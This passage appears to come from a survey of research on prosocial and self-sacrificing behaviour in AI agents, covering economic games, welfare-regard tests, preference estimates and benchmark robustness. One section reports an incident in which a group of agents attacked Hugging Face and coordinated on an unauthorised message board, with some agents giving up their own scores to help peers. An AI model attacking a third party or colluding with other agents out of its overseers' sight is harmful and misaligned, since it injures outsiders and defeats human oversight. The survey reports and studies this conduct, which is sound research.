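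In those games, agents often proposed removals but almost never passed them. Agents without extended reasoning voted for their own removal bills 66 per cent of the time when a preview showed that the law would remove only others, but 19 per cent of the time when it would remove them too. One bill that did pass, in a group of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents, removed four of the five members at once, including the agent that proposed it. All three votes in favour came from agents that the law removed, and the one agent that remained had voted against it. The group was the only one of 40 to avoid starvation under these conditions. A full lake could have supported four members, but by the time of the removal the stock had fallen below half of the lake's capacity.

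An agent can also vote for its own removal without realising it. In another test, agents voted on a law that would remove an agent only if the stock later fell very low, and they had to work out from the catch figures who that would be. The agent at risk approved the law 54 per cent of the time. When the prompt named the agent at risk, that agent's approval fell to 15 per cent, while approval by the others fell only from 56 to 51 per cent. A vote for the law is therefore poor evidence of self-sacrifice when the prompt doesn't name the agent at risk.

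### Giving up work for another agent

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, replaced points with work. They define welfare regard as a disposition to consider, for their own sake, how one's actions might benefit or harm others who may have a welfare. They tested five models in seven environments, some of which measured comforting words or safeguards in experiments. In three environments, an agent could help another only by giving up some of its own work:

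- *Computing queue*: The agent's six jobs of about 18 minutes each fill two processors until a fixed deadline. Another agent has six jobs of about 3 minutes each, and can run none of them unless the first agent makes room.
- *Software tests*: The agent has just enough capacity to run its six batches of tests. Giving away a quarter of it lets the other agent run all 12 of its smaller batches, and leaves the giver able to complete four.
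- *Purchasing*: The agent has just enough money for the six items on its list. Giving away $1,987 buys all eight items on the other agent's list and costs the giver at least one of its own.

| Model | Queue: share of own jobs given up | Tests: gave capacity | Purchasing: gave $1,987 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19% | 36% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23% | 95% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16% | 86% | 8% |
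| Grok 4.3 | 34% | 88% | 19% |
| Kimi K3 | 18% | 98% | 4% |

GPT-5.5 almost always made the gift in the test environment and almost never in purchasing, although in both, a gift let the other agent finish its whole list and left the giver one or two items short on its own. The instructions may explain much of this. The purchasing prompt included an instruction to complete the assigned task and a warning that money given away would not be available for the agent's own list. GPT-5.5 cited its required list turn after turn when it refused. In the test environment, the agent was instructed only to do what the situation called for. Opus 4.8 still sometimes justified keeping its capacity by citing a "mandate" to clear its own backlog, though its instructions contained no such mandate.

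Whether these gifts raise the total depends on how it is measured. The purchasing gift adds eight items and removes one, but if the giver drops its $1,875 desk chairs, the total value of the two agents' purchases rises by only $112. In the test environment, the pair completes 10 more batches but uses 4,000 fewer units of capacity, because the giver's remaining share doesn't divide evenly into its large batches.

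Like any score based only on what an agent gives up, the queue score ignores what the other agent gains. It counts only the jobs an agent cancels. One cancelled job frees about 18 minutes on a processor, roughly enough for all six of the other agent's jobs. In one published exchange, Grok offered to cancel four of its jobs so that the other agent could run its six. Cancelling four would score four times as high as cancelling one, but would help the other agent about as much.

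### Price, recipient and distress

Cassel's team looked more closely at what Opus 4.8's help depends on. In one experiment, Opus monitored conversations in which one agent insulted another. It could intervene, but the prompt stated how many other conversations would then go unreviewed. In three of the six conversations tested, Opus always intervened when that number was zero or one, about half the time when it was 30, and 18 per cent of the time when it was 200. In the other three, it intervened at least 80 per cent of the time regardless of the number.

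This is a clear response to opportunity cost, the value of what the agent could have done instead. But the participants in the unreviewed conversations bear most of the loss, and the monitor loses little. The experiment therefore measures how Opus 4.8 weighs one party's interests against those of others, rather than what it would give up itself.

The recipient's name made a large difference even when the payoffs were identical. In the purchasing environment, Opus 4.8 gave money in 55 per cent of sessions when the prompt named the other agent as Claude Opus 4.8, and in 21 per cent when the prompt named it as GPT-5.5. Which model actually ran the other agent made no significant difference. In some of its reasoning, Opus argued that copies of itself weren't really competing. An agent that regards the recipient as itself may not see the gift as a sacrifice for someone else.

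To test the effect of distress, the researchers told Opus 4.8 that it had about 12 minutes left, just enough to finish its task, and showed it a message from an agent working on a difficult proof. The message came in five versions, from calm to despairing. Opus kept working on its task when the message showed no, mild or moderate distress, and very often replied when it showed high or extreme distress. However, the versions also differ in how much help the sender seems to need. The sender has "got a path" in the mild version but has been stuck for hours in the high-distress version, so Opus may have responded to the need as well as to the emotion.

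### Self-sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. According to Cassel and colleagues' summary of METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some agents risked or gave up their own task scores to test techniques that could help the others. METR attributes their participation to "a general inclination to help their peers". This sacrifice raised the payoffs of some other agents but lowered those of Hugging Face, which the group was attacking.

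Several other explanations are possible, including for the experiments. One is that agents may give because they are persuaded to. In the computing queue, Grok asked for room in only 23 per cent of its sessions as the recipient, while the other models asked in at least 86 per cent, and Grok got much less room than they did. In one purchasing session, Opus 4.8 gave the money after the other agent corrected its arithmetic. If persuasion is the main cause, agents should rarely give when nobody asks.

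A model may also be imitating the people in its training text, who often praise self-sacrifice and expect colleagues to help each other. It could then write what a considerate colleague would write without giving any weight to the recipient's welfare. This explanation fits the response to distress, but it is hard to test because concern for others would often produce the same words.

Third, training on shared goals may have taught agents to treat the group's success as their own. Some commentators on the incident suspect training in which several agents learn together. An agent may also assume that everyone works for the same employer. In the purchasing environment, Opus 4.8 sometimes reasoned about what was best for the department that both agents served. On that assumption, giving money to the other purchasing desk is more like sensible use of a common budget than a sacrifice. Researchers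 could separate this from concern for the recipient by giving the two agents rival employers and keeping the payoffs the same. Cassel and colleagues add that the agents in the incident may have identified with the whole swarm, in which case helping other agents was a way of helping themselves.

### Does a model have anything to lose?

All these studies face the objection that a model may lose nothing when it gives up points, turns or its place in a game. A person who gives away 10 dollars has 10 dollars less to spend, but a model has no use for the points it gives away. In Rehm's single-prompt votes, there was no game to be removed from, because the experiment ended with the model's answer. If the model had nothing at stake, its choice wasn't a sacrifice, even if the researchers labelled it one.

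Researchers can reply that the behaviour matters whatever causes it. When an agent cancels its jobs in a real computing queue, its operator gets fewer results and someone else gets more. Operators need to know how often this happens. Cassel and colleagues take this position when they say that they measure "apparent" welfare regard. They think it is worth measuring because it affects how groups of agents behave, and because it might be genuine.

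The word "apparent" means that the score can't establish that a model cares about the recipient or experiences a loss. Cassel and colleagues acknowledge that the same actions could come from a general aversion to signs of distress, from following human norms or from an assumption of shared goals. They also don't know what is good for a model, so they judge both the giver's loss and the recipient's benefit by analogy with people. The reply justifies collecting the score, but not calling the agent selfless.

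Another reply is that a loss can be real if it sets back an agent's assigned task. If an operator tells an agent to finish six jobs by a deadline and the agent cancels one to help another agent, it has fallen short of its goal, whether or not it minds. Some results suggest that models weigh such losses when they decide. Opus 4.8 intervened less often the more it stood to lose, and Rehm's voters were much less willing to approve a removal when the prompt named them as the one to be removed. Game theory also only requires a payoff to reflect a player's preferences, not its feelings.

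That defence works best if the choices are consistent, and many of these weren't. A model accepted or refused the same loss depending on a note in the prompt or the recipient's name. Even if a model consistently gave less as the loss grew, this wouldn't show that the loss was a real one for the model, because a simple program can be written to do the same.

A cost tied to a task may also fall on someone other than the agent, as when an agent gives away its user's money. The jobs, the test capacity and the $1,987 belonged to the agent's operator. In the purchasing environment, both lists belonged to the same department, which might have been glad to give up one set of desk chairs for eight extra items. If the other agent had worked for a different company, the transfer would have earned the same sacrifice score but left the department $1,987 poorer.

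## Reducing many choices to one number

A model that has played several games has several scores, but people who compare models usually want one. To get one, some researchers assume that all the choices depend on a single quantity, the weight a player puts on other people's payoffs, and estimate that weight. Others score each game separately and average the results.

### An angle for concern about others

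The best-known estimate is *social value orientation* (SVO), which psychologists express as an angle. Many of them use the slider measure, which the psychologist Ryan Murphy and two colleagues published in 2011. The player answers six items, each with nine ways of allocating points between the player and a stranger. The researcher averages the allocations and calculates

SVO = arctan[(mean to other − 50) ÷ (mean to self − 50)].

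The score is an angle on a graph with the player's own points on the horizontal axis and the stranger's on the vertical axis. It is measured at the point (50, 50), from the horizontal to the line that runs to the player's average allocation. Angles above 57.15 degrees count as altruistic, those from 22.45 to 57.15 as prosocial, those from −12.04 to 22.45 as individualistic, and anything lower as competitive.

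The prompts in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) include all six items. The table shows the first and last option of each item and the choices of two imaginary players. One always picks the option with the smallest gap between the two payoffs. The other picks the option with the highest total or, where the totals are practically equal, as in item 1, the one that gives them the most points.

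| Item | First and last option (self, other) | Smallest gap | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 50 to 50, 100 | 75, 75 | 100, 50 |
| 2 | 85, 15 to 100, 50 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 |
| 3 | 50, 100 to 85, 85 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| 4 | 50, 100 to 85, 15 | 63, 68 | 50, 100 |
| 5 | 85, 85 to 85, 15 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| 6 | 100, 50 to 85, 85 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| Mean | | 82.17, 74.67 | 84.17, 75.83 |

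The player who minimises the gap scores arctan(24.67 ÷ 32.17), or 37.48 degrees, and the player who maximises the total scores 37.09. Both count as prosocial, and both scores round to 37 degrees. But in an ordinary dictator game, where a gift doesn't change the total, the gap-minimiser would give half and the total-maximiser would give nothing.

The angle is also a poor measure of how much weight a player gives the stranger's points. Suppose a player values each of those points at *w* times one of their own. Any *w* from just above zero to about a third leads to the same six choices and an angle of 8 degrees, and any *w* from 0.55 to 0.9 leads to the choices in the last column and an angle of 37 degrees. In the human sample that Saponara's team used, 9 per cent of people scored 8 degrees and 14 per cent scored 37.

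### An instruction or a measurement?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made early use of the slider measure on language models in *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They told models such as GPT-4 to be altruistic, prosocial, individualistic or competitive and checked how close each model's angle came to the target. The models tended towards neutral values rather than pronounced ones.

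Saponara's team tested whether an angle carries over to a different game, the centipede game. They used eight models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning switched off. In the centipede game, two players take turns either ending the game or passing. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn, and whoever ends the game takes three-quarters of it. If nobody has ended it after six turns, both players get nothing in one version and equal shares in the other. By backward induction, selfish players should end the game on the first turn in both versions.

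On that turn, player A can take 30 points and leave player B 10. If A passes and B then stops, A gets 20 and B gets 60. By passing, A gives up 10 points and B gains 50, which is worthwhile to A if the weight A gives B's points, relative to A's own, is more than 0.2. By the fifth turn, the player who passes gives up 90 points and the other gains 130, so the weight must exceed 0.69. A player with a fixed weight who always expects the other to stop next should therefore pass early and stop later.

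Without further instructions, most models behaved much more predictably than people. Several stopped at nearly every turn, while GPT-5.1 always passed in the version with equal shares. The researchers then gave each model the slider choices of real participants, along with the resulting angle and label, and told it to act accordingly. They did this for 56 sets of choices and weighted the results by how common each set was among people.

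This brought the models closer to human play. The average gap between the models' and humans' probability of stopping fell from 0.32 to 0.24 in the version that ends with nothing, and from 0.46 to 0.28 in the other. Higher angles generally made models less likely to stop, except on the last turn of the version that ends with nothing, where passing would hurt both players.

The fit was still modest. In the version that ends with nothing, tossing a coin at every turn would have matched the human results more closely than six of the eight models did. In the other version, GPT-5.4 Mini came closest to people even though its success rate on the test of the rules was below 23 per cent, so a close match to human choices doesn't require much understanding of the game.

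Saponara and colleagues also had the models complete the slider measure themselves. For these models, the angle worked better as an instruction than as a measurement. On average, a model's own angle had no detectable relation to how it played the centipede game. GPT-5.4 scored as self-interested when it chose for itself and as prosocial when it predicted what a participant would choose. Listing the nine options in reverse order also changed the angles.

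### Weights for being ahead and behind

SVO treats the other player's points as equally valuable whoever has more. In 1999, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people dislike unequal payoffs, and dislike them differently depending on which side they are on. For two players, their formula is

utility = own payoff − *a* × (amount ahead) − *b* × (amount behind).

Only one of the last two terms applies at a time. The weight for being ahead is *a*, and the weight for being behind is *b* (economists usually write these as β and α). If *a* is 0.6, a player with 70 points facing one with 30 has a utility of 70 − 0.6 × 40, or 46. An even split would give that player a utility of 50, so they would prefer it despite getting 20 fewer points.

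We can work out what a dictator with these preferences does. If the pot is 1 and the gift is *g*, a dictator who gives less than half is ahead by 1 − 2*g*, so

utility = (1 − *g*) − *a*(1 − 2*g*) = (1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1)*g*.

Utility rises with the gift only if 2*a* − 1 is positive. A dictator therefore gives nothing if *a* is below 0.5 and half if *a* is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, every gift up to half yields the same utility.

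An even split thus shows only that *a* is at least 0.5. Players with weights of 0.6 and 0.9 make the same gift, though the second cares much more about the lead. Researchers can tell them apart by making gifts less valuable to the recipient. If the recipient gets only a quarter of each unit given, a player prefers to give only when *a* exceeds 0.8.

When the gift *g* is above half, the dictator is behind by 2*g* − 1, and utility is (1 − *g*) − *b*(2*g* − 1). This falls as the gift grows unless *b* is below −0.5, which would mean the dictator enjoys being behind. The formula therefore can't explain the offers above half that some models make. It also fits a gift of 30 per cent poorly, because that gift is a best choice only when *a* is exactly 0.5.

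### Are models more averse to inequality than people?

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a US Federal Reserve working paper, estimated both weights from dictator games played by ten open-weight models, all since superseded. Most models gave about half. Google's Gemma 3 always gave nothing in the basic game, so the team couldn't estimate its weights. The table shows ordinary weights, converted from the logarithms listed in the paper.

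| | Weight for being ahead (*a*) | Weight for being behind (*b*) |
|---|---|---|
| People (pooled from earlier studies) | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.30 |
| Phi 4 | 1.48 | 1.82 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.32 | 1.75 |
| OLMo 2 | 3.68 | 1.10 |

Cook and colleagues conclude that every model with an estimate except Maverick is notably more averse to inequality than people are. The direction of the difference is plausible, since a player who mostly splits evenly must have an *a* of at least 0.5 and the human average is lower. The sizes of the differences are much less certain.

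One reason to doubt estimates of *a* above 1 is that they imply a player who is ahead would gain by destroying their own money. Throwing away 10 dollars costs 10 but shortens the lead by 10, which is worth 14.8 to a player with Phi 4's estimated weight. Cook's team didn't test whether any model would do this.

The estimates also depend on an assumption about randomness. The formula predicts a single best offer, but a model's offers vary, so the team assumed that the probability of an offer is proportional to e^(utility ÷ λ), where λ is the amount of noise. In a dictator game, there are three unknowns (*a*, *b* and λ), but the offers determine only two quantities. These are (2*a* − 1)/λ, which sets how quickly offers become rarer below half, and (1 + 2*b*)/λ, which does the same above half. For Phi 4, weights of about 1.0 and 0.7 with half the λ predict the same offers as the estimated weights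 of 1.48 and 1.82, so we can't tell from the offers alone which pair is right.

The game was also unusual in that the dictator kept the whole pot if the recipient refused the offer. The dictator therefore had nothing to lose from a refusal, yet Phi 4's stated reason for offering 40 per cent was that such offers are commonly accepted. That is a reason to be generous in an ultimatum game. Some of what the formula counts as dislike of inequality may therefore be repeated advice about ultimatum games.

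If the weights described something stable, they should stay the same when the same payoffs are described differently. Cook's team turned the dictator game into a currency trade, in which a trader can offer a buyer a discount on a position worth $100,000. If the buyer accepts, the trader loses the discount, and if the buyer refuses, the trader gets the full price. The models' offers moved towards zero, and those of both Llama 4 models fell to zero. This needn't be a defect, since few people would give a stranger half of a currency position either. But it means a weight estimated from a dictator game describes behaviour only in games that look like dictator games.

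The model's role also mattered. Mistral Small 3.2 recommended giving about 6 per cent when it advised the dictator, and gave about 51 per cent when the prompt told it to be the dictator. Assigning models one of 60 fictional American identities had little effect on most of them. Identity explained 65 per cent of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6 per cent in the other models' offers.

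The team also shifted offers by changing the model's internal activations, using a method close to the persona vectors that Sun and Zhang used. The team built its vector from currency-trading prompts that described the model as either "rationally optimizing" or "fair and equitable". Adding the vector during an ordinary dictator game moved offers towards zero, and subtracting it moved them towards half. Even Gemma 3 moved towards an equal split, but only at extreme settings.

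### Averaging scores from different games

The other way to get a single number is to score each model from 0 to 1 on each quality and average each model's scores. This doesn't require a theory of preferences. Suppose two models have these scores.

| | Sharing | Honesty | Cooperation | Equal weights | Honesty counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.525 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.65 |

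With equal weights, the models tie. If honesty counts double, model A gets (0.9 + 2 × 0.3 + 0.6) ÷ 4 = 0.525 and model B gets (0.5 + 2 × 0.8 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.65. Both sets of weights, including the equal one, are judgements, and neither is more scientific than the other. A shop that wants an agent to handle refunds, for example, has good reason to care most about honesty.

Researchers can also change the weights without meaning to. If a benchmark contains two sharing games and each model scores the same in both, sharing counts double, and model A leads by 0.675 to 0.575. The choice of games therefore affects the weights, and it often depends on which games were easiest to adapt.

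The scale matters in the same way. Suppose the sharing score is the fraction a model gives away, and the researcher decides that giving half is fair enough to earn full marks. Both models now score 1 for sharing, and with equal weights model B leads by 0.77 to 0.63, although neither the models' behaviour nor the official weights have changed.

An average also lets a high score for sharing offset a low score for honesty. If that seems wrong, the researcher can multiply the three scores and take the cube root, which penalises a very low score more heavily. Model B then leads by 0.58 to 0.55. Or the researcher can report only the lowest score, and model B then leads by 0.5 to 0.3.

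### Is there a trait behind the scores?

Averaging is easier to defend if the scores reflect a common trait. Each game is then an imperfect measurement of the same thing, and the errors partly cancel out. Psychologists have a standard formula for this. If *k* scores correlate at *r* with one another, the reliability of their average is

*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Reliability here means the fraction of the variation in the average score that comes from what the game scores have in common. With four games and a correlation of 0.3 between their scores, reliability is 0.63. With a correlation of 0.1, it is only 0.31, so more than two-thirds of the variation comes from factors specific to each game.

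There is fairly good evidence of a common trait in people. In 2014, Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand reported that people who pay a cost to benefit others in one game tend to do so in other games, and named this tendency the "cooperative phenotype". It appears in the dictator game, the trust game, the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. Researchers have also linked behaviour in such games to helping outside the laboratory. Later work on more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States found that cooperation is stable across settings and over time.

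This supports combining sharing and cooperation scores for people, but not adding honesty, which none of those four games tests. Biziou-van-Pol's experiment showed that an honesty score can rise or fall as cooperation increases, depending on whether the white lie costs the liar money or benefits both sides. Peysakhovich and his colleagues found no correlation between cooperating and paying to punish others, which is a reason to keep punishment out of a prosocial average.

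The human result may not carry over to models. To repeat it, researchers would need to correlate scores across many models, and models from the same developer are hardly independent. Some results suggest that one score can be a poor predictor of another. For example, in experiments by Cassel's team, GPT-5.5 gave away testing capacity far more readily than money.

### The same features in several games

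Researchers can also look for a common cause inside an open model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. They gave it pairs of dictator-game prompts that differed in one word, calling it either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. The model gave away 49 per cent of the pot when called generous, 22 per cent when called selfish and 46 per cent when the prompt assigned no character.

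They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features are often easier to interpret than the raw activations. The team selected the 2,048 features (about 0.02 per cent of the total) that differed most consistently between the generous and selfish prompts.

The researchers tested whether these features affect giving or merely accompany it by copying their values from one condition into the other. One group of 328 features was relatively more active in tasks that need several steps of reasoning, such as school mathematics. When the model had a generous prompt but these features were given their values from the selfish prompt, giving fell by 10.3 percentage points. Copying the values of 327 features that were relatively more active in quick judgements lowered giving by only 1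 point, and copying those of an equally large random selection of the remaining features lowered it by 0.6 points.

The more important test for a single score was whether the effect carried over to other games. The team combined both groups into one direction and added it to or subtracted it from the model's activations while the model played. In the trust game, the model normally sent 16 per cent of its money, but it sent 43 per cent with the direction added and 3 per cent with it subtracted. Contributions to a public good and offers in the ultimatum game shifted the same way. The model's answers to three short numerical puzzles barely changed, so the intervention wasn't simply making it write larger numbers.

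Sharing, trusting and contributing therefore rely partly on the same internal mechanisms in this model. But the direction may not represent altruism. Adding it also raised the lowest offer the model would accept as a responder in the ultimatum game, whereas a player who cared more about the proposer's payoff would accept lower offers, because a refusal leaves both with nothing. Adding the direction also increased gifts even when each unit given was worth only a quarter of a unit to the recipient, which lowers the total payoff. A preference for fair shares fits this pattern better than a concern for other people's payoffs, and some of the features promoted words such as "split" and "equal".

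Zhang and colleagues also changed the features artificially, which shows that one internal direction can affect behaviour in several games, as Cook's result did for two. It doesn't show that this direction normally causes the differences between models, or between two prompts for the same model, because behaviour in each game could still vary for separate reasons when nobody intervenes.

### Profiles of ability

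If no single trait explains the scores, researchers can estimate several. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did this for entries in a contest based on Melting Pot, a collection of simulated worlds in which agents interact with unfamiliar partners. The entries ranged from agents that had learned by trial and error to a hand-written program, and none were language models.

The organisers had tested the entries in 51 scenarios and labelled each scenario with the social demands it made, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. Tešić's team kept seven demands that were associated with lower scores. For each entry, they estimated an ability to meet each demand, and a "base chance" that replaces the ability when a scenario doesn't make that demand. They predicted an entry's score in a scenario by multiplying the seven resulting numbers.

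For example, an entry might have a base chance of 0.95 and abilities of 0.6 for reciprocity and 0.5 for forgiveness. In a scenario that demands only these two abilities, its predicted score is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.95⁵, or 0.23. In a scenario with none of the seven demands, it is 0.95⁷, or 0.70. Multiplying the numbers, unlike averaging them, prevents a strength in one ability from fully compensating for a weakness in another.

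In the profiles, some entries with low contest scores did better than high-scoring ones on reciprocity, following conventions and behaving prosocially towards newcomers. The high-scoring entries had higher base chances, meaning they did well where none of these abilities was needed. The hand-written program, which was tailored to particular worlds, won the contest. Anyone who used the contest score to measure cooperativeness would have picked the wrong agents for some purposes.

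The contest behind the ability scores recorded what the tested agents earned on average, not what their partners earned. An entry could therefore get a high score for reciprocity by earning well in scenarios labelled as requiring it, possibly at its partners' expense. Some demands also occurred in only a few scenarios, so the estimates for those abilities are uncertain. Tešić and colleagues left out the entries whose scores the method predicted badly.

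### Action, reasoning and communication

*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives separate scores for players' actions, stated reasoning and messages, rather than for different abilities. Eleven models and 50 people played 24 games. The table shows the average scores for the hardest group of games, in which players hide information from each other. The last column is the simple average of the three scores.

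| | Actions | Reasoning | Communication | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 86.8 | 85.7 |
| People | 80.7 | 77.5 | 84.7 | 81.0 |
| GPT-5 pro | 82.2 | 92.0 | 66.8 | 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 78.2 | 94.0 | 58.0 | 76.7 |

People and GPT-5 pro have almost the same average score, but GPT-5 pro scored much higher on reasoning and much lower on communication. Xie's team found the same pattern in the other models built for long reasoning. By default, the benchmark weights the available parts equally and leaves out communication when players can't send messages. A model like GPT-5 pro can therefore get a higher overall score just because messaging is unavailable.

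The benchmark contains many of the same games, but its scores don't measure prosocial behaviour. The action scores can include payoffs and wins, and one of the games is Kuhn poker, a simplified form of poker in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so bluffing well shows competence rather than kindness. The separate scores can reveal a mismatch, such as a player that cooperates for several rounds while its reasoning describes a plan to exploit the partner's trust later.

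Detecting such a plan depends on the model stating it, and stated reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Xie and colleagues accept this and treat the reasoning score as a measure of the explanation's quality. They used Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models they were testing, to judge the explanations, though they report that the main conclusions held with other judges.

They also conclude that people are more consistent than models across the three kinds of evidence. This holds in Kuhn poker for the models in the table, since people's three scores lie between 68 and 72, while Claude's range from 78 to 85. But across the hardest games as a group, Claude's averages differ by about 2 points at most, and people's differ by 7.

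## Rewording, stakes and behaviour outside the game

A score from a game should describe the model and not just the prompt. To check this, researchers can reword the prompt without changing the game itself, and the score should stay about the same. They can also test whether the score helps predict what the model does outside the game, as it should if it measures something general.

### A dictator game in many wordings

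Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, ran the first check on the dictator game at the University of Passau. They wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions and gave each version to a model ten times, for up to 100 answers in each condition. They then varied three things, one at a time, with eight variations of each:

- *The system prompt*, which is the standing instruction a model receives before the user's message. One was empty, three were short and generic, and four were the much longer prompts of the DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini chatbots.
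- *The amount*, from small whole numbers to numbers with 20 decimal places.
- *The unit*, including several currencies, litres of water and kilograms of rice.

The eight models, all since superseded, were DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Most centred on an even split whatever the system prompt, amount or unit. When they departed from it, they usually gave more than half, and Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the pot. Qwen, however, kept more for itself than the others.

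The short system prompts made little difference, except to Mixtral. The DeepSeek chatbot's prompt made DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Llama more generous, and Grok's prompt did the same to Gemini, GPT and Llama. However, the paper also lists Llama among the models that system prompts hardly affected, so the effect on Llama is unclear. Researchers often test models with a short generic prompt, while companies run them with long ones, so laboratory scores may not match how the product behaves.

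The strangest result was that Gemini gave away far more when the prompt measured the pot in "BTC" than in "Bitcoin", even though BTC is the usual abbreviation for bitcoin and the amount was the same. Claude and DeepSeek gave away close to half in almost every condition.

Einwiller and colleagues judged these differences from plots rather than statistical tests. Each model also converted its own free-text replies into numbers, so some of the erratic results could come from that conversion rather than from the model's choices.

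### Which changes should matter

Some changes to a game create a different task, so instability isn't always a fault. Einwiller and colleagues point out that this applies to the amounts and units they varied. For example, a model that gives a smaller share of larger sums, as people do, is not malfunctioning. Gemini did the opposite and became more generous as the amount grew.

| Change to the dictator game | Effect on the payoffs | Should the gift change? |
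|---|---|---|
| "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin" | None | No |
| Same options in the opposite order | None | No |
| Recipient called "Employee 47" instead of "Player A" | None | Perhaps, if the giver feels closer to colleagues |
| 1,000 dollars instead of 10 | More at stake for both | Perhaps, since people tend to give a smaller share |
| Litres of water instead of dollars | A different good | Perhaps, if the recipient needs water |
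| Each unit worth three to the recipient | A gift helps more | Yes, if the giver cares how much the recipient gets |

Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, turn this distinction into a test. They divide a prompt into *x* (everything that affects the payoffs) and *z* (everything else). A model's behaviour is portable if its choices depend only on *x*.

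They wrote 40 descriptions of each of seven tasks, changing the story but not the payoffs, and gave them to four small or medium-sized models, including GPT-4.1-nano and Llama 3.1 70B. For each model and task, they used the answers to some of the descriptions to fit a simple rule that predicts the choice from the payoffs. They then applied this rule to a held-back description and compared it with a rule fitted directly to that description. The difference is scored 0 if the two rules lead to the same pattern of predictions and choices, and 1 if the patterns don't overlap at all.

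| Task | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Choosing between lotteries | 0.05 |
| Guessing game | about 0.20 |
| Two-player payoff tables | about 0.20 |
| Public goods game | 0.46 |
| Ultimatum game | 0.48 |
| Dictator game | 0.53 |
| Trust game | 0.53 |

Results therefore carried over worst for the games that researchers use to measure prosocial behaviour. A difference of 0.53 is an upper limit on how far any score between 0 and 1, computed from the predictions and choices, could differ between the two rules, so it doesn't mean that gifts changed by half the pot.

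Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the average difference from 0.37 to 0.33. It helped most with the payoff tables, where it removed four-fifths of the difference, but it increased the difference in the ultimatum game by about a fifth. Dong and colleagues suggest that reasoning can direct a model towards the payoffs or towards whatever idea of fairness the story suggests.

Their definition is strict for social games. A dictator who gives more to "Employee 47" than to "Player A" fails the test, although many people would defend being kinder to a colleague. It helps to count changes of content separately from changes of form. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) does this for 12 open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card.

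Changes of form, such as presenting the same history as prose instead of a table, significantly altered behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, compared with 56 of 111 for changes of content, such as a selfish persona or a moral description of the actions. The few effects of form could be very large. When Bin Tareaf listed the two actions of the prisoner's dilemma in the opposite order, cooperation fell by 58 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and 40 for Llama 3.1 8B.

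Multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't quite fit either category, because it changes the content of the prompt but not the incentives. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* found that it still changed how much agents cooperated. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls on researchers to test their results against variations like these before they draw conclusions.

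### The form of the answer

Even when the game stays the same, researchers have to decide how the model should answer. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) measured how much this choice matters, using GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

In one experiment, the models made 25 decisions about dividing 100 points with another player. The exchange rate between points and payoffs varied, so a player sometimes had to give up little of its own payoff to benefit the other and sometimes a lot. Wang's team scored the choices for consistency on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that one stable set of preferences could explain all 25. The score falls if a player chooses one division over another and later does the reverse when both are available. In comparable experiments, people average between 0.86 and 0.97.

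| Model | One question at a time, free answer | All 25 questions in one prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

The format hardly affected the two larger models but made the two smaller ones less consistent. A high consistency score doesn't show that a model is generous, since an agent that always keeps everything also scores 1. But consistency matters for prosocial scores, because estimating the weight a model puts on another player's payoff makes sense only if its choices reflect a stable weight.

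In a second experiment, the models played the dictator, ultimatum and public goods games and a game about risk. Having them choose from 21 options instead of answering freely significantly changed their choices in 55 per cent of comparisons, for both large and small models. GPT-4o could be almost perfectly consistent within one format and still choose differently in another. Personas changed choices in 36 per cent of comparisons, and occupations had more effect than traits such as age or gender.

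Wang and colleagues draw seven recommendations from their results and from the practice of experimental economics:

- use the model's default temperature (the setting that controls how random its answers are) and a fixed random seed;
- assign no persona unless the study is about personas;
- include the kind of payment rule that human participants receive;
- add examples and comprehension questions, especially for complex tasks;
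- ask multiple questions one at a time;
- let the model answer freely where possible;
- report how many replies were invalid.

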